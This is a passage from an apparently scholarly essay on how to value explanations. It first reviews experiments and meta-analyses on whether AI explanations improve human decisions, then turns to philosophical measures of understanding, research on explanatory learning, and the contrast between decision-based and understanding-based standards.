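Readers who know nothing about how the image relates to the disease or how often the model is right have no basis for judging the prediction or the explanation. Guo and colleagues conclude that an explanation can help these readers only if it contains direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

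### Fake reviews, beer reviews and a model audit

Guo and colleagues tried out their framework by reanalysing two earlier experiments. In the first, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95 percent interval 7 to 13). Showing similar reviews as examples raised it by 8 points (4 to 11), and even highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points (3 to 10).

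In the second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The explanations highlighted words that supported the model's preferred answer, words that supported each of the two answers, or an adaptive mix of these. In a fourth version, human experts chose the words. The changes in accuracy were tiny:

| Explanation | Books | Beer |
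|---|---|---|
| For the preferred answer | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| For both answers | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |
| Adaptive mix | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| By experts | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

The framework gives a reason for the difference. People are bad at spotting fake reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left plenty of room for help. In the sentiment task, nearly all the explanations gave the ideal reasoner almost no information beyond what it could get from people's own decisions. Guo and colleagues say that their method, applied before the experiment, would have predicted the disappointing result.

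That's plausible, but the researchers already knew the results, and there were only two experiments. The ceilings are also approximate. People read whole reviews, while the ideal reasoner's score came from grouped ones. The hotel review data did not include the explanations people had seen, so the researchers had to recreate them. A better test would be to predict the outcomes of new experiments.

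Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to interpretability, research that tries to explain how AI models produce their outputs. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. The task was to judge, from a prompt and a model's continuation of it, whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. Each explanation described the one to five most important features.

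Accuracy didn't change when the explanation described one or two features. It rose by 0.02 with three features, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five (0.03 to 0.05). The ideal reasoner gained nothing more after the third feature, so the judges' further gains came from making better use of information that three features already contained.

But no people took part in this audit. A language model, Qwen3-14B, replaced the human judges, and it had also written the descriptions of the features. The results therefore show that one AI system can make some use of explanations of another, but it is still unknown whether a human auditor would gain as much.

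### What a hundred experiments show on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions. It analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Guo and colleagues mistakenly cite it as covering "370 studies", which overstates the amount of evidence, because many experiments supplied several effect sizes.

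The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and each reported how well people, an AI system and the two together performed a task. To compare such different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The supplement to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), gives separate averages for the 142 effect sizes with an explanation and the 228 without one:

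| People with AI compared with | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |

People did considerably better with AI help than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better at the task alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

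This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may appear. The two columns pool experiments with different tasks, people and AI systems, so they aren't a randomised comparison. The results also varied widely, and only about 2 percent of the variation in the second comparison came from sampling error. An average difference near zero could result from explanations helping on some tasks and doing harm on others.

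Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found a similar pattern in the same data. They checked whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

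The finding fits what Guo and colleagues say about readers who have no basis for judging an explanation. Someone who sees the correct answers can learn when the AI tends to be wrong and what its explanations look like when it is. The typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback.

Still, only 24 effect sizes combined explanations with feedback, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a correlation. (They also count 172 effect sizes with explanations, where the preprint's supplement has 142, so even the basic coding is uncertain.)

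### Newer trials

Medicine has produced many of the recent experiments, and their results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, covers 13 studies of whether explanations improve clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. This tally does not account for the size and quality of the studies, but it does not support the idea that explanations reliably help.

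*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging trials. In it, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from the language model GPT-4. The advice was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

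Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Seeing the list of possible diagnoses did not clearly improve accuracy over working alone.

The 7.2-point difference is the better estimate of what the explanation added, but it doesn't isolate the explanation's effect, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 15 without, and that extra correct answer could account for much of the difference. The estimate was also less certain after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics (7.0 points, −0.9 to 14.9). An experiment that gave both groups the same diagnoses and varied only the reasoning would isolate that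 effect better.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer to this design, because participants answered after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation of it. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7 percent both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8 to 62.0 percent. The results showed no sign that the explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes, though the intervals were wide enough to allow for a moderate effect in either direction.

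Explanations can also make people trust an AI system more, whether it's right or wrong. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a news report on an August 2026 study in *Radiology*, better rationales led readers of chest images to reject fewer of the AI's correct suggestions but accept more of its incorrect ones. Readers with more expertise were somewhat less likely to accept the incorrect ones.

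This trade is worthwhile only if the AI is right often enough. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an explanation makes people accept correct advice 80 percent of the time instead of 70, and incorrect advice 45 percent of the time instead of 30. If the AI is right in 80 percent of cases, people's accuracy rises from 70 to 75 percent. If it's right only half the time, their accuracy falls from 70 to 67.5 percent, so the result of testing an explanation depends on the accuracy of the AI used in the test.

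People who know less about a subject may have more to gain from explanations. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) examined how well lay people understand radiology reports with AI help, and found that explanations were associated with more accurate final decisions. The study counted a decision as accurate when the majority vote matched an expert's answer, so it doesn't show how much an individual reader gained.

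### Training a model to write useful explanations

The experiments so far tested whether explanations designed on other grounds helped people. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. People had to decide whether a short social media post was written by a person or an AI model. The explanations listed hints about what to look for, such as informal emotional language, but did not state the answer.

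The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw hints from leading language models. The volunteers were right 51.3 percent of the time, barely better than chance, even though they learned the correct answer after each post. So feedback on about nine posts, the average per volunteer, is not enough to make explanations useful.

The researchers then used these decisions to train a model to predict what people would decide after reading a given post and set of hints. Finally, they trained the language model Qwen 3.6 to write hints that, according to this model's predictions, would make a correct decision more likely.

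In a new experiment, 693 people received hints from one of four versions of the model, assigned at random. With the version trained on human decisions, people's estimated accuracy was 63.7 percent (60.4 to 66.8). It was 55.1 percent (50.9 to 59.2) with a version trained on decisions by a language model acting as a participant, and 51.0 percent (47.5 to 54.5) with a version trained to write hints that an AI judge preferred. This last version learned to identify the posts correctly itself, but people who received its hints were no more accurate than the other groups.

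The weaker result from simulated decisions is a reason to be cautious about the model audit. When the language model simulated a participant, it was right 76.4 percent of the time, while people given the same kind of hints scored close to chance. The researchers suggest that the model could already recognise AI writing, so its decisions showed little about which hints would help people who couldn't. A language model that judges an audit may have the same advantage over a human auditor.

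All four groups received hints, so this experiment doesn't measure the behavioural value of having an explanation rather than none. It's also unclear whether the best hints taught people anything. A phrase like "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests an AI author without saying so, and the training rewarded any wording that led to the right answer. If people were mostly picking up the model's verdict from its wording, telling them the verdict would have been simpler. Harding and colleagues made a similar point about recommendations. A follow-up test without hints would help show whether people had learned anything.

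### How measurements mislead

Many researchers ask people how good or helpful an explanation seems instead of measuring whether it improves their decisions. Shu and colleagues cite two experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that show how this can mislead. In one, people's trust in and preference for different kinds of explanation did not predict how well they performed with them. In the other, the design that helped people most received the worst ratings.

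Persuasive explanations have a similar problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30 percent of the people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was about the same among people who also saw neutral explanations, but lower among those who saw persuasive ones. These results are only suggestive because the analysis was exploratory and the predictions-only group had just 80 people.

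A badly chosen task can make a good explanation look useless. This happens when people already do almost as well as possible, as in the sentiment experiment, or when they lack the information they need to find the right answer. Berger and colleagues report an argument by Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline that some experiments left out information that even an ideal reasoner would have needed to identify the correct responses. Blaming participants for poor judgement in such an experiment would be unfair.

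The opposite mistake is to give people too little background, which can make a poor explanation look valuable. Suppose the doctors in the biopsy example don't know that only 30 percent of patients have the disease, and order biopsies for 60 percent of the high-risk group and 20 percent of the low-risk group. Their payoff is 0.47, less than the 0.5 they would get by never ordering one. An explanation that merely stopped them from ordering biopsies would raise their payoff by 0.03, but telling them the 30 percent figure might work just as well. The 0.03 gain is larger than the theoretic value of 0.025, and Guo and colleagues treat a gain above the theoretic value as a sign of a badly designed task.

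The choice of baseline matters too. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues in which people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with AI help. People did better with help, but still worse than the AI alone, which reached 73 percent. On a bird identification task, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent, so the combination was better than either.

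To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers should compare people who see a prediction and its explanation with people who see only the prediction. Neither of the comparisons above does this. A comparison with people who have no AI help measures the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation. Published results from that comparison may also be biased, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if they showed an improvement over people alone.

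The ideal reasoner can also be a misleading baseline if people know things the data leave out. A doctor who has examined the patient may have noticed shortness of breath, which an X-ray doesn't record. Guo and colleagues suggest adding the doctors' unaided decisions to the ideal reasoner's information. If the reasoner's payoff rises, the doctors know something the data don't contain, and the estimate of what an explanation could achieve was too low.

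## Rating an explanation by what it adds to human understanding

The experiments on biopsies, hotel reviews and social media posts measured people's choices, so an explanation that changed nobody's choice would have scored zero, however much people learned from it. Under the understanding standard, the learning itself counts. Its defenders have to explain why learning should count when nobody acts on it, and how to tell whether people have learned anything.

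### Two reasons to want new understanding

Lombrozo's *The Instrumental Value of Explanations* quotes Strevens: "If science provides anything of intrinsic value, it is explanation." Strevens grants that prediction and control are useful, but thinks that people who do science for its own sake do it to understand. Carl Hempel, who did much to shape the modern theory of explanation, wrote with Paul Oppenheim in 1948 that explanation is important because of its power to predict. But in 1962 he described curiosity as a second motive for science, separate from the practical one.

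If a machine always told people what would happen and what to do, but never why, most people would probably still want to know why. This suggests that they value understanding for more than its uses. Lombrozo explains this wish differently. On her account, people can't tell in advance which explanations will prove useful, so they respond to signs of usefulness, such as simplicity and breadth, and come to like those for themselves. She also cites the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who compares the satisfaction of an explanation to an orgasm because both reward people for doing something useful, whether or not they have the use in mind.

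This may well be where the feeling comes from. But as Lombrozo accepts, it doesn't refute the claim that understanding has intrinsic value. Parents' love for their children presumably also evolved because it was useful, but few people conclude that children matter only as a means to something else.

A different claim is that new explanations matter because they change which questions people can ask. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that a scientist's language limits the hypotheses she can state. If she can only adjust the numbers in an equation, she can discover only what different numbers would express, whereas inventing new concepts lets her restate the whole problem. Similarly, if a short circuit had burned the house down and Alice taught Bob about electricity, he could ask for the first time whether his own wiring was safe.

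One can accept either claim and reject the other. If Strevens is right, a student who comes to understand why the moon always shows us the same face has gained something valuable in itself, even though the explanation is old and leads to no new research. Someone who thinks understanding is only a tool can still value new concepts for the inventions they lead to. Historians can check whether a new concept led to new questions, but no experiment could show that understanding is valuable in itself.

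The two claims suggest different answers about whose understanding counts. If understanding is valuable in itself, the student's large gain is enough, even though humanity gains nothing. If understanding is valuable because it leads to new questions, an explanation's value depends mostly on whether it is new to everyone. King warns that a hypothesis is not new just because the person judging it has never come across it.

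### Three measures

If understanding is the ability to work out how things would have differed, one way to measure what an explanation adds is to count how many more what-if questions people can answer correctly after hearing it than before. Saatsi draws here on Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward, who rank an explanation higher when it covers a wider range of such questions. Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski similarly rate explanations on five dimensions, including how easily people can follow the reasoning and how well the explanation connects with other theories.

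Galileo's law of falling bodies makes a simple example:

Distance fallen = ½ × g × time²

With g at 9.8 metres per second squared, a stone falls 4.9 metres in the first second. The law also tells us what would happen if it fell for two seconds (19.6 metres). But it doesn't tell us what would happen on the moon. For that we need Newton, who showed how g depends on the mass and radius of the body the stone is falling towards:

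g = G × mass ÷ radius²

G is a constant of nature. The moon has about 1/81 of the earth's mass and 0.273 of its radius, so g there is 9.8 × (1/81) ÷ 0.273², or about 1.6, and the stone falls only 0.8 metres in the first second. Someone with Newton's explanation can answer every question that someone with Galileo's law can answer, and many more, so Newton's is clearly better on this measure.

Two explanations are much harder to rank when they answer different questions. Counting the questions each one answers doesn't help, because anyone can generate as many as they like (what if the object fell for 2.1 seconds, or 2.11?), so somebody has to decide which questions matter.

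Michael Friedman proposed a different measure in 1974. In his view, science adds to understanding by reducing the number of facts that people have to accept without explanation. For example, squeezing a gas into half the space doubles its pressure (Boyle's law), and light gases spread faster than heavy ones (Graham's law). Physicists can derive both laws from the idea that a gas is made of moving molecules, so they have to accept only one fact without explanation instead of two.

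Facts are hard to count, though. Joining Boyle's law to Kepler's laws with an "and" turns several laws into one but explains nothing. Philip Kitcher therefore counted patterns of argument instead. On his view, understanding grows when people can derive more conclusions by reusing fewer patterns. Saatsi adds that a unification gains nothing if it exists only in how we write things down. For example, the same equation describes small swings of a pendulum and the current in certain electrical circuits, but nobody would use the pendulum to explain the circuit.

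Henk de Regt's measure is intelligibility. He calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Suppose we heat a sealed can of gas. Anyone who pictures the molecules can see that they will speed up and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. Intelligibility depends on the person as well as the theory, since a physicist may see consequences that a beginner can't.

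The molecular theory of gases does well on all three measures, but the measures don't always agree. Meteorologists can use a computer simulation to answer a huge number of what-if questions about the weather and still not see why a given change produces a given storm. They understand a great deal if we count the answers they produce with the computer, but they may understand little if we count only what they can work out for themselves.

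### When a strange explanation is right

None of these measures lowers an explanation's rating for being unfamiliar. Continental drift shows why that is reasonable. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. Most geologists found this very hard to believe. They already believed that the same fossils turn up in Brazil and southern Africa because land bridges had once connected the continents and later sunk.

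Drift accounted for the fossils, the matching coastlines and the traces of ancient ice sheets in places that are now hot. It does well by Friedman's measure because one assumption covers all of this. It also gave people a good new question, how fast the Atlantic is widening, which nobody could sensibly have asked while they thought the continents stood still. Wegener believed that surveys showed Greenland moving away from Europe by many metres a year. His answer was far too high, since the real figure is a couple of centimetres.

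Wegener's critics had good reasons to doubt his version of continental drift, though its strangeness wasn't one of them. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that the forces Wegener had suggested were far too weak to move a continent. Most geologists accepted drift only in the 1960s, after magnetic patterns in the sea floor showed that new crust was forming along mid-ocean ridges. An unfamiliar theory may do badly on de Regt's measure at first, because scientists need time to learn to see what follows from it, but this gets easier with practice.

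### Explaining as a way to learn

Lombrozo mainly argues that explaining is useful because it helps people discover things and apply them to new cases. In one experiment she describes, by Michelene Chi and colleagues, some students explained a text about the circulatory system to themselves as they read it, while others read it twice. The students who explained the text did better both on questions about what it said and on questions they could answer only by drawing inferences from it.

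Joseph Williams and Lombrozo gave people eight robots to study, four from each of two alien categories. An obvious feature sorted six of the robots correctly, and a subtler one sorted all eight. The researchers asked some people to explain why each robot belonged to its category, while others described the robots, thought aloud or studied however they liked. Most people found the rule that worked for six robots, but those who explained were significantly more likely to find the one that worked for all eight. Trying to explain seems to have made them dissatisfied with exceptions.

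This dissatisfaction can hinder learning. When Williams and colleagues used categories that no single rule fully covered, people who had to explain them learned more slowly. Explaining can also make people miss details. Cristine Legare and Lombrozo gave preschool children a toy in which a crank turned a fan through a set of coloured gears. Children who explained the toy learned more about how it worked, such as that gear size matters, than children who only observed it, but the observers remembered the colours better.

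These experiments give good evidence that the effort of explaining improves learning, at least when there is a pattern to find. They are weaker evidence about the value of receiving an explanation, because the students and children had to produce their own, and someone who reads a finished one may skip the work that helped. Lombrozo argues that the findings extend to science, since scientists have the same minds as everyone else, but she acknowledges that most of the experiments involve small changes of belief rather than scientific revolutions.

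### The feeling of understanding

People who think they understand something are often wrong. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, locks and helicopters. In the first study, 16 graduate students at Yale rated a list of 48 items, wrote out step by step how some of the items work, and then rated their understanding again. They also answered a harder question about each item they had explained, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forward. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker or absent when they asked about capital cities, recipes or the plots of films.

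Explanations from other people can also produce a false sense of understanding. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues (2008) wrote good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The bad one restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The researchers then made a second version of each explanation, adding that brain scans had shown activity in a relevant area, which had no bearing on whether the explanation was good.

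The 81 people without training in the subject could tell good explanations from bad ones. But when a bad explanation mentioned the brain, their average rating rose from clearly unsatisfying to about neutral. The irrelevant neuroscience also raised the ratings given by 22 students on a neuroscience course. It did not raise the ratings given by 48 experts, who thought it made the good explanations worse.

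Even a reasonable preference for certain explanations can mislead people. Lombrozo told people about an alien whose two symptoms could come from one disease or from two separate diseases together. A majority preferred the single disease even when the figures they had seen made the pair more likely. They behaved as though simplicity alone gave the single disease an initial 80 percent chance, or odds of four to one. Someone who started with those odds and learned that the pair was twice as common would still favour the single disease by two to one. Lombrozo also reports that just explaining why something might be true makes people think it more likely, as when they explain why people who like risks would make better firefighters.

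The feeling of understanding is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is good. Asking people to show what they know can make that feeling more accurate, because Rozenblit and Keil's students became more realistic about their own understanding as soon as they had to do so.

### Testing what people can do afterwards

The computer scientist Donald Michie suggested such a test in 1988. He called a machine learner weak if it makes better predictions as it gets more data, and strong if it also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner can teach people what it has learned, and they then do better than they would have by studying the data alone.

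Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, reported the first successful demonstration. They disguised the definition of a grandparent as a rule about chemical reactions and gave examples to 43 students with some training in logic. Of the 22 who tried to find the rule themselves, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new questions, and 5.24 after they saw the rule that a computer program had learned from the same examples.

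Practice might account for some of this improvement, but a second group of 21 students saw the rule before answering any questions and averaged 4.33. The first group, including the successful student, averaged 2.0 without the rule. So the explanation added more than two points out of seven for students who could rarely have found the rule on their own.

It's less clear how much they understood. In an earlier experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, 78 students answered questions about similar rules and tried to give each rule a meaningful name. Those who recognised the grandparent rule scored 6.56 out of 7, compared with 5.04 for those who gave it a wrong name. A student can evidently apply a rule fairly well without seeing what it means.

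A machine's explanation can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, defined the effect of an explanation as follows:

Explanatory effect = average score after studying the explanation − average score after studying examples alone

This looks like the behavioural value that Guo and colleagues measure, except that here people study explanations first and then face new cases without them. In a typical experiment on decisions, people can see an explanation of the case they are deciding.

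The researchers disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands. They compared 29 people who learned from examples with 29 who also saw explanations of the program's strategy. The explanations helped in positions winnable in two moves, where the strategy is to make two threats at once while leaving the opponent none (p = 0.028). They made no difference in positions winnable in one move. In positions that take three moves to win, people did worse after seeing the explanations (p = 0.005).

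Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" to account for this pattern. An explanation won't help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem directly, as with a win in one move. It will do harm if it is too complicated to learn in full, because people then act on a fragment of it. They measure complexity by the number of possible strategies a learner would have to search through, which in their game is 32ⁿ for a strategy with n rules. People in the general sample seemed able to manage about two rules (1,024 possibilities), and a group of students about four (roughly a million). The three-move strategy has seven rules, which gives about 34 billion possibilities.

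This account is plausible, but the researchers estimated the limits from the same experiment that they then used to support the account. They also analysed only people with middling scores at the start. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect.

Later trials were less encouraging. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people to sort fruit by weight using a balance. The 79 people in the analysis did better at sorting if they had first learned the easier task of merging two sorted rows (p = 0.001). Explanations from a machine-learned program had no significant effect on their scores in either task.

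In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues used language models to write the explanations. People had to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. The best test splits the possible faults evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that separates a single fault from the other seven gives only 0.54. The researchers then checked whether people could apply the strategy to blocked water pipes and to finding a number in a list.

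Among the 144 people in the analysis, the explanations made no significant difference in any of the three settings. Yet AI judges had rated explanations from this method above the hand-written templates of earlier trials, including those from the island game. Short explanations by human experts may have helped people who had started well, but this result came from splitting the sample after the main analysis had found no significant effect. It fits the idea of a cognitive window but needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

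King wants to apply Michie's criterion to AI systems that do science. He suggests that the strongest test is whether scientists can use what the system teaches them to solve problems, make predictions or design experiments that they couldn't before. He includes a controlled study of human performance among the criteria for the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims for AI systems that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. He also requires the explanation to be faithful to the evidence and reasoning behind the discovery. King's test is much harder than the trials above, where the researchers already knew the right strategy and the learners were beginners. A study in which chess grandmasters learned from an AI system comes closer to it.

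### Is this the decision standard again?

If we judge understanding by performance, a defender of the decision standard can claim that understanding is a special case of usefulness for decisions. Answering a question is a choice between possible answers. If we give a learner one point for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, the understanding an explanation adds is the increase in the learner's expected score. This is the same formula we used for the burnt house, applied to a quiz instead of the roof. Understanding would then just be usefulness across a larger set of decisions.

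We can try this on Bob by asking him whether a house like the one that burned would have caught fire in four cases: with thatch in a drought, with thatch in a wet summer, with tiles in a drought, and with tiles in a wet summer. The correct answers are yes, no, no and no, because a fire needs both thatch and drought. Before Alice speaks, Bob is sure of the first and last answers and has an even chance of getting each of the others right, so he can expect three points.

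| What Alice says | Gain in Bob's choice of roof | Expected points out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 3 |
| "Because of the thatch" | +0.11 | 3 |
| "Because of the drought" | −0.04 | 3 |
| "A fire needs both thatch and drought" | +0.11 | 4 |

Once "because of the thatch" has ruled out drought alone as the cause, Bob leans towards the right answer about tiles in a drought and the wrong answer about thatch in a wet summer. He has learned something, but the two effects cancel out and he does no better on the quiz. If Alice tells him that a fire needs both thatch and drought, he answers everything correctly. For deciding what to do about his roof, though, this fuller explanation is exactly as useful as the shorter one.

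The objection is right that one formula can express both standards. But the formula doesn't specify where the points come from, and the standards differ on that. Under the decision standard, a question counts only if its answer matters to Bob's goals. If he'll never live under tiles, questions about tiles count only under the understanding standard.

Harding and colleagues allow goals to be very abstract, so a defender could reply that Bob may simply want to know. The two standards would then give the same result for Bob, but only because he values understanding for its own sake, which is a large part of Strevens's claim. They would still give different results for a listener who has no such wish.

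People can also perform well without understanding. Bob would get full marks if Alice gave him the four answers to memorise. Michie's test makes this kind of cheating harder by using cases that people haven't seen, but people can still handle new cases skilfully without insight. In the island game, Ai and colleagues asked 30 people from the general sample to describe the strategy behind their moves. For the two-move positions, only 2 of 37 answers from people who had seen explanations described the strategy well, compared with 1 of 33 from people who hadn't. An explanation could therefore improve people's play, which is enough for someone who cares only about winning, without enabling them to say why a move was good.

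New questions are a problem for both standards. A quiz can include only the questions its author has thought of, just as a decision problem can include only the possibilities somebody has listed. A teacher can write a fair exam on continental drift today, but in 1912 nobody would have thought to ask how fast the Atlantic was widening, so an exam from that year would have missed part of what Wegener's explanation could help people understand.

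## When the person cannot act on the explanation

Many explanations are as little use to the people who hear them as facts about tiled houses are to Bob. But an explanation can be useless to someone for several reasons, and the two standards differ more for some of these reasons than for others.

An explanation may be relevant to a person's choice but not strong enough to change it. Or the cause may be something the person can't alter, such as their age, their genes or what they did last year. In Hanson's road accident, the town council can cut the shrubbery at the corner, but the victim's family can't. And nobody can stop a massive star from exploding as a supernova when its core runs out of fuel and collapses.

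| Situation | Value under the decision standard | Value under the understanding standard |
|---|---|---|
| The best choice stays the same | None | Depends on what the person learns |
| This person can't change the cause | None, unless it changes some other choice | The same as if they could |
| Someone else can change the cause | High for whoever can act, low for others unless they have influence | The same for anyone who learns as much |
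| Nobody can change the cause | None for most people | Possibly very high |

An explanation can be useful even to someone who can't change the cause it identifies. A farmer can't end a drought, but if she learns that drought killed her maize, she can plant something hardier next year.

### A test result that changes nothing

Suppose a patient has a 30 percent risk of a disease. Treatment brings a benefit of 1 if she has the disease and does 0.5 of harm whether she has it or not, so it is worthwhile only if her risk is above 50 percent. After a test, her risk will be estimated at either 45 or 15 percent, with equal probability.

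Without the test, her expected payoff from treatment is −0.2. It becomes −0.05 if the test raises her estimated risk to 45 percent and −0.35 if the test lowers it to 15 percent. Declining treatment has a payoff of 0, so she should decline whatever the test shows, and the test has no value for her decision.

Her beliefs do become more accurate. One common measure of accuracy, the quadratic score, gives each stated probability a penalty:

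Penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if she has the disease and 0 if she doesn't. Her expected penalties are:

- Without the test: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21
- At 45 percent: 0.45 × 0.55² + 0.55 × 0.45² = 0.2475
- At 15 percent: 0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15² = 0.1275

Her expected penalty averages 0.1875 across the two results, so the test improves her score by 0.0225. After the bad result, her expected penalty is higher than it was before the test, because 45 percent is closer to 50 percent, where the outcome is most uncertain. But it would have been higher still, at 0.27, if she had stuck to 30 percent.

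A defender of the decision standard can account for the 0.0225 improvement in the quadratic score by treating the score as a summary of many decisions she might face. Suppose she doesn't yet know what the treatment will cost. At a cost of 0.4, the test would be worth 0.025, because half the time it would lead her to a treatment with an expected payoff of 0.05. If every cost from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the test would be worth 0.01125 on average, exactly half the improvement in the quadratic score.

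Guo and colleagues note that every payoff function has an equivalent scoring rule for beliefs. The rule for her treatment decision gives the same score to beliefs of 15, 30 and 45 percent because all three lead her to decline, whereas the quadratic rule rewards her for telling them apart. Accuracy alone does not determine which rule to use.

Understanding is also different from accurate belief. The test might change her estimate of the risk without helping her understand why she has it. Her doctor's explanation of how one of her genes contributes to the risk might leave her estimate unchanged. That explanation would not improve her treatment decision or her quadratic score, but she would understand more.

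### Finding a use for the explanation

Defenders of the decision standard have several ways to find value in an explanation when the listener can't change the cause.

An explanation can help people plan around an outcome they can't change. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disease, and the child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can settle the question years before symptoms appear, though the person can't change the gene. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found that people who knew they had the disease made quite different choices from untested people, for instance about when to retire.

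People who cannot act on an explanation can also pass it on to someone who can. For example, the victim's family can write to the council about the shrubbery. The more likely the council is to listen, the more useful the explanation is to the family.

Other choices concern responsibility for something that has already happened. In an example by Harding and colleagues, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause. He also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders whether that is another. He will apologise for being late, but he doesn't want to bring up the birthday if Charlie isn't upset about it. His payoffs are:

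| Bob's apology | Charlie is cross only about the lateness | Charlie is cross about both |
|---|---|---|
| For the lateness | +1 | −1 |
| For both | −1 | +1 |

Bob considers the two possibilities equally likely, so without an explanation his expected gain is 0. While Charlie is out of the room, Alice has time to name only one cause, and she says, "Because you were late." If Bob takes this literally, he learns nothing. But if he thinks about why Alice chose that answer, he realises that she would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered. He then apologises only for being late and gains a full point, although he can't change anything he did.

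These are real choices, and in each case someone could check whether the explanation improved them. A supernova is harder. For cases like this, a defender can turn to the scoring game that Harding and colleagues use when Alice doesn't know what Bob is deciding. They call it the manipulation game. The listener names one variable, which earns this score:

Score = total probability of the background conditions in which some change to that variable would change whether the fact holds

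At the burnt house, where a fire needs both thatch and drought, naming the thatch scores 0.8 (the share of dry summers) and naming the drought scores 0.1 (the share of thatched houses). Before Alice speaks, the two look equally good to Bob, so he picks at random and his expected score is 0.45. A literal Bob who always picks the best option then names whichever cause Alice gives, so he gains 0.35 if she says "because of the thatch" and loses 0.35 if she says "because of the drought".

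Bob can name the drought even though he cannot end one. Similarly, a listener can learn what decides whether a star's core will collapse even though he cannot affect it. Suppose he thinks the deciding factor is either mass or chemical composition, and considers the two equally likely. If mass is the right answer, the explanation "because it was so massive" raises his expected score from 0.5 to 1.

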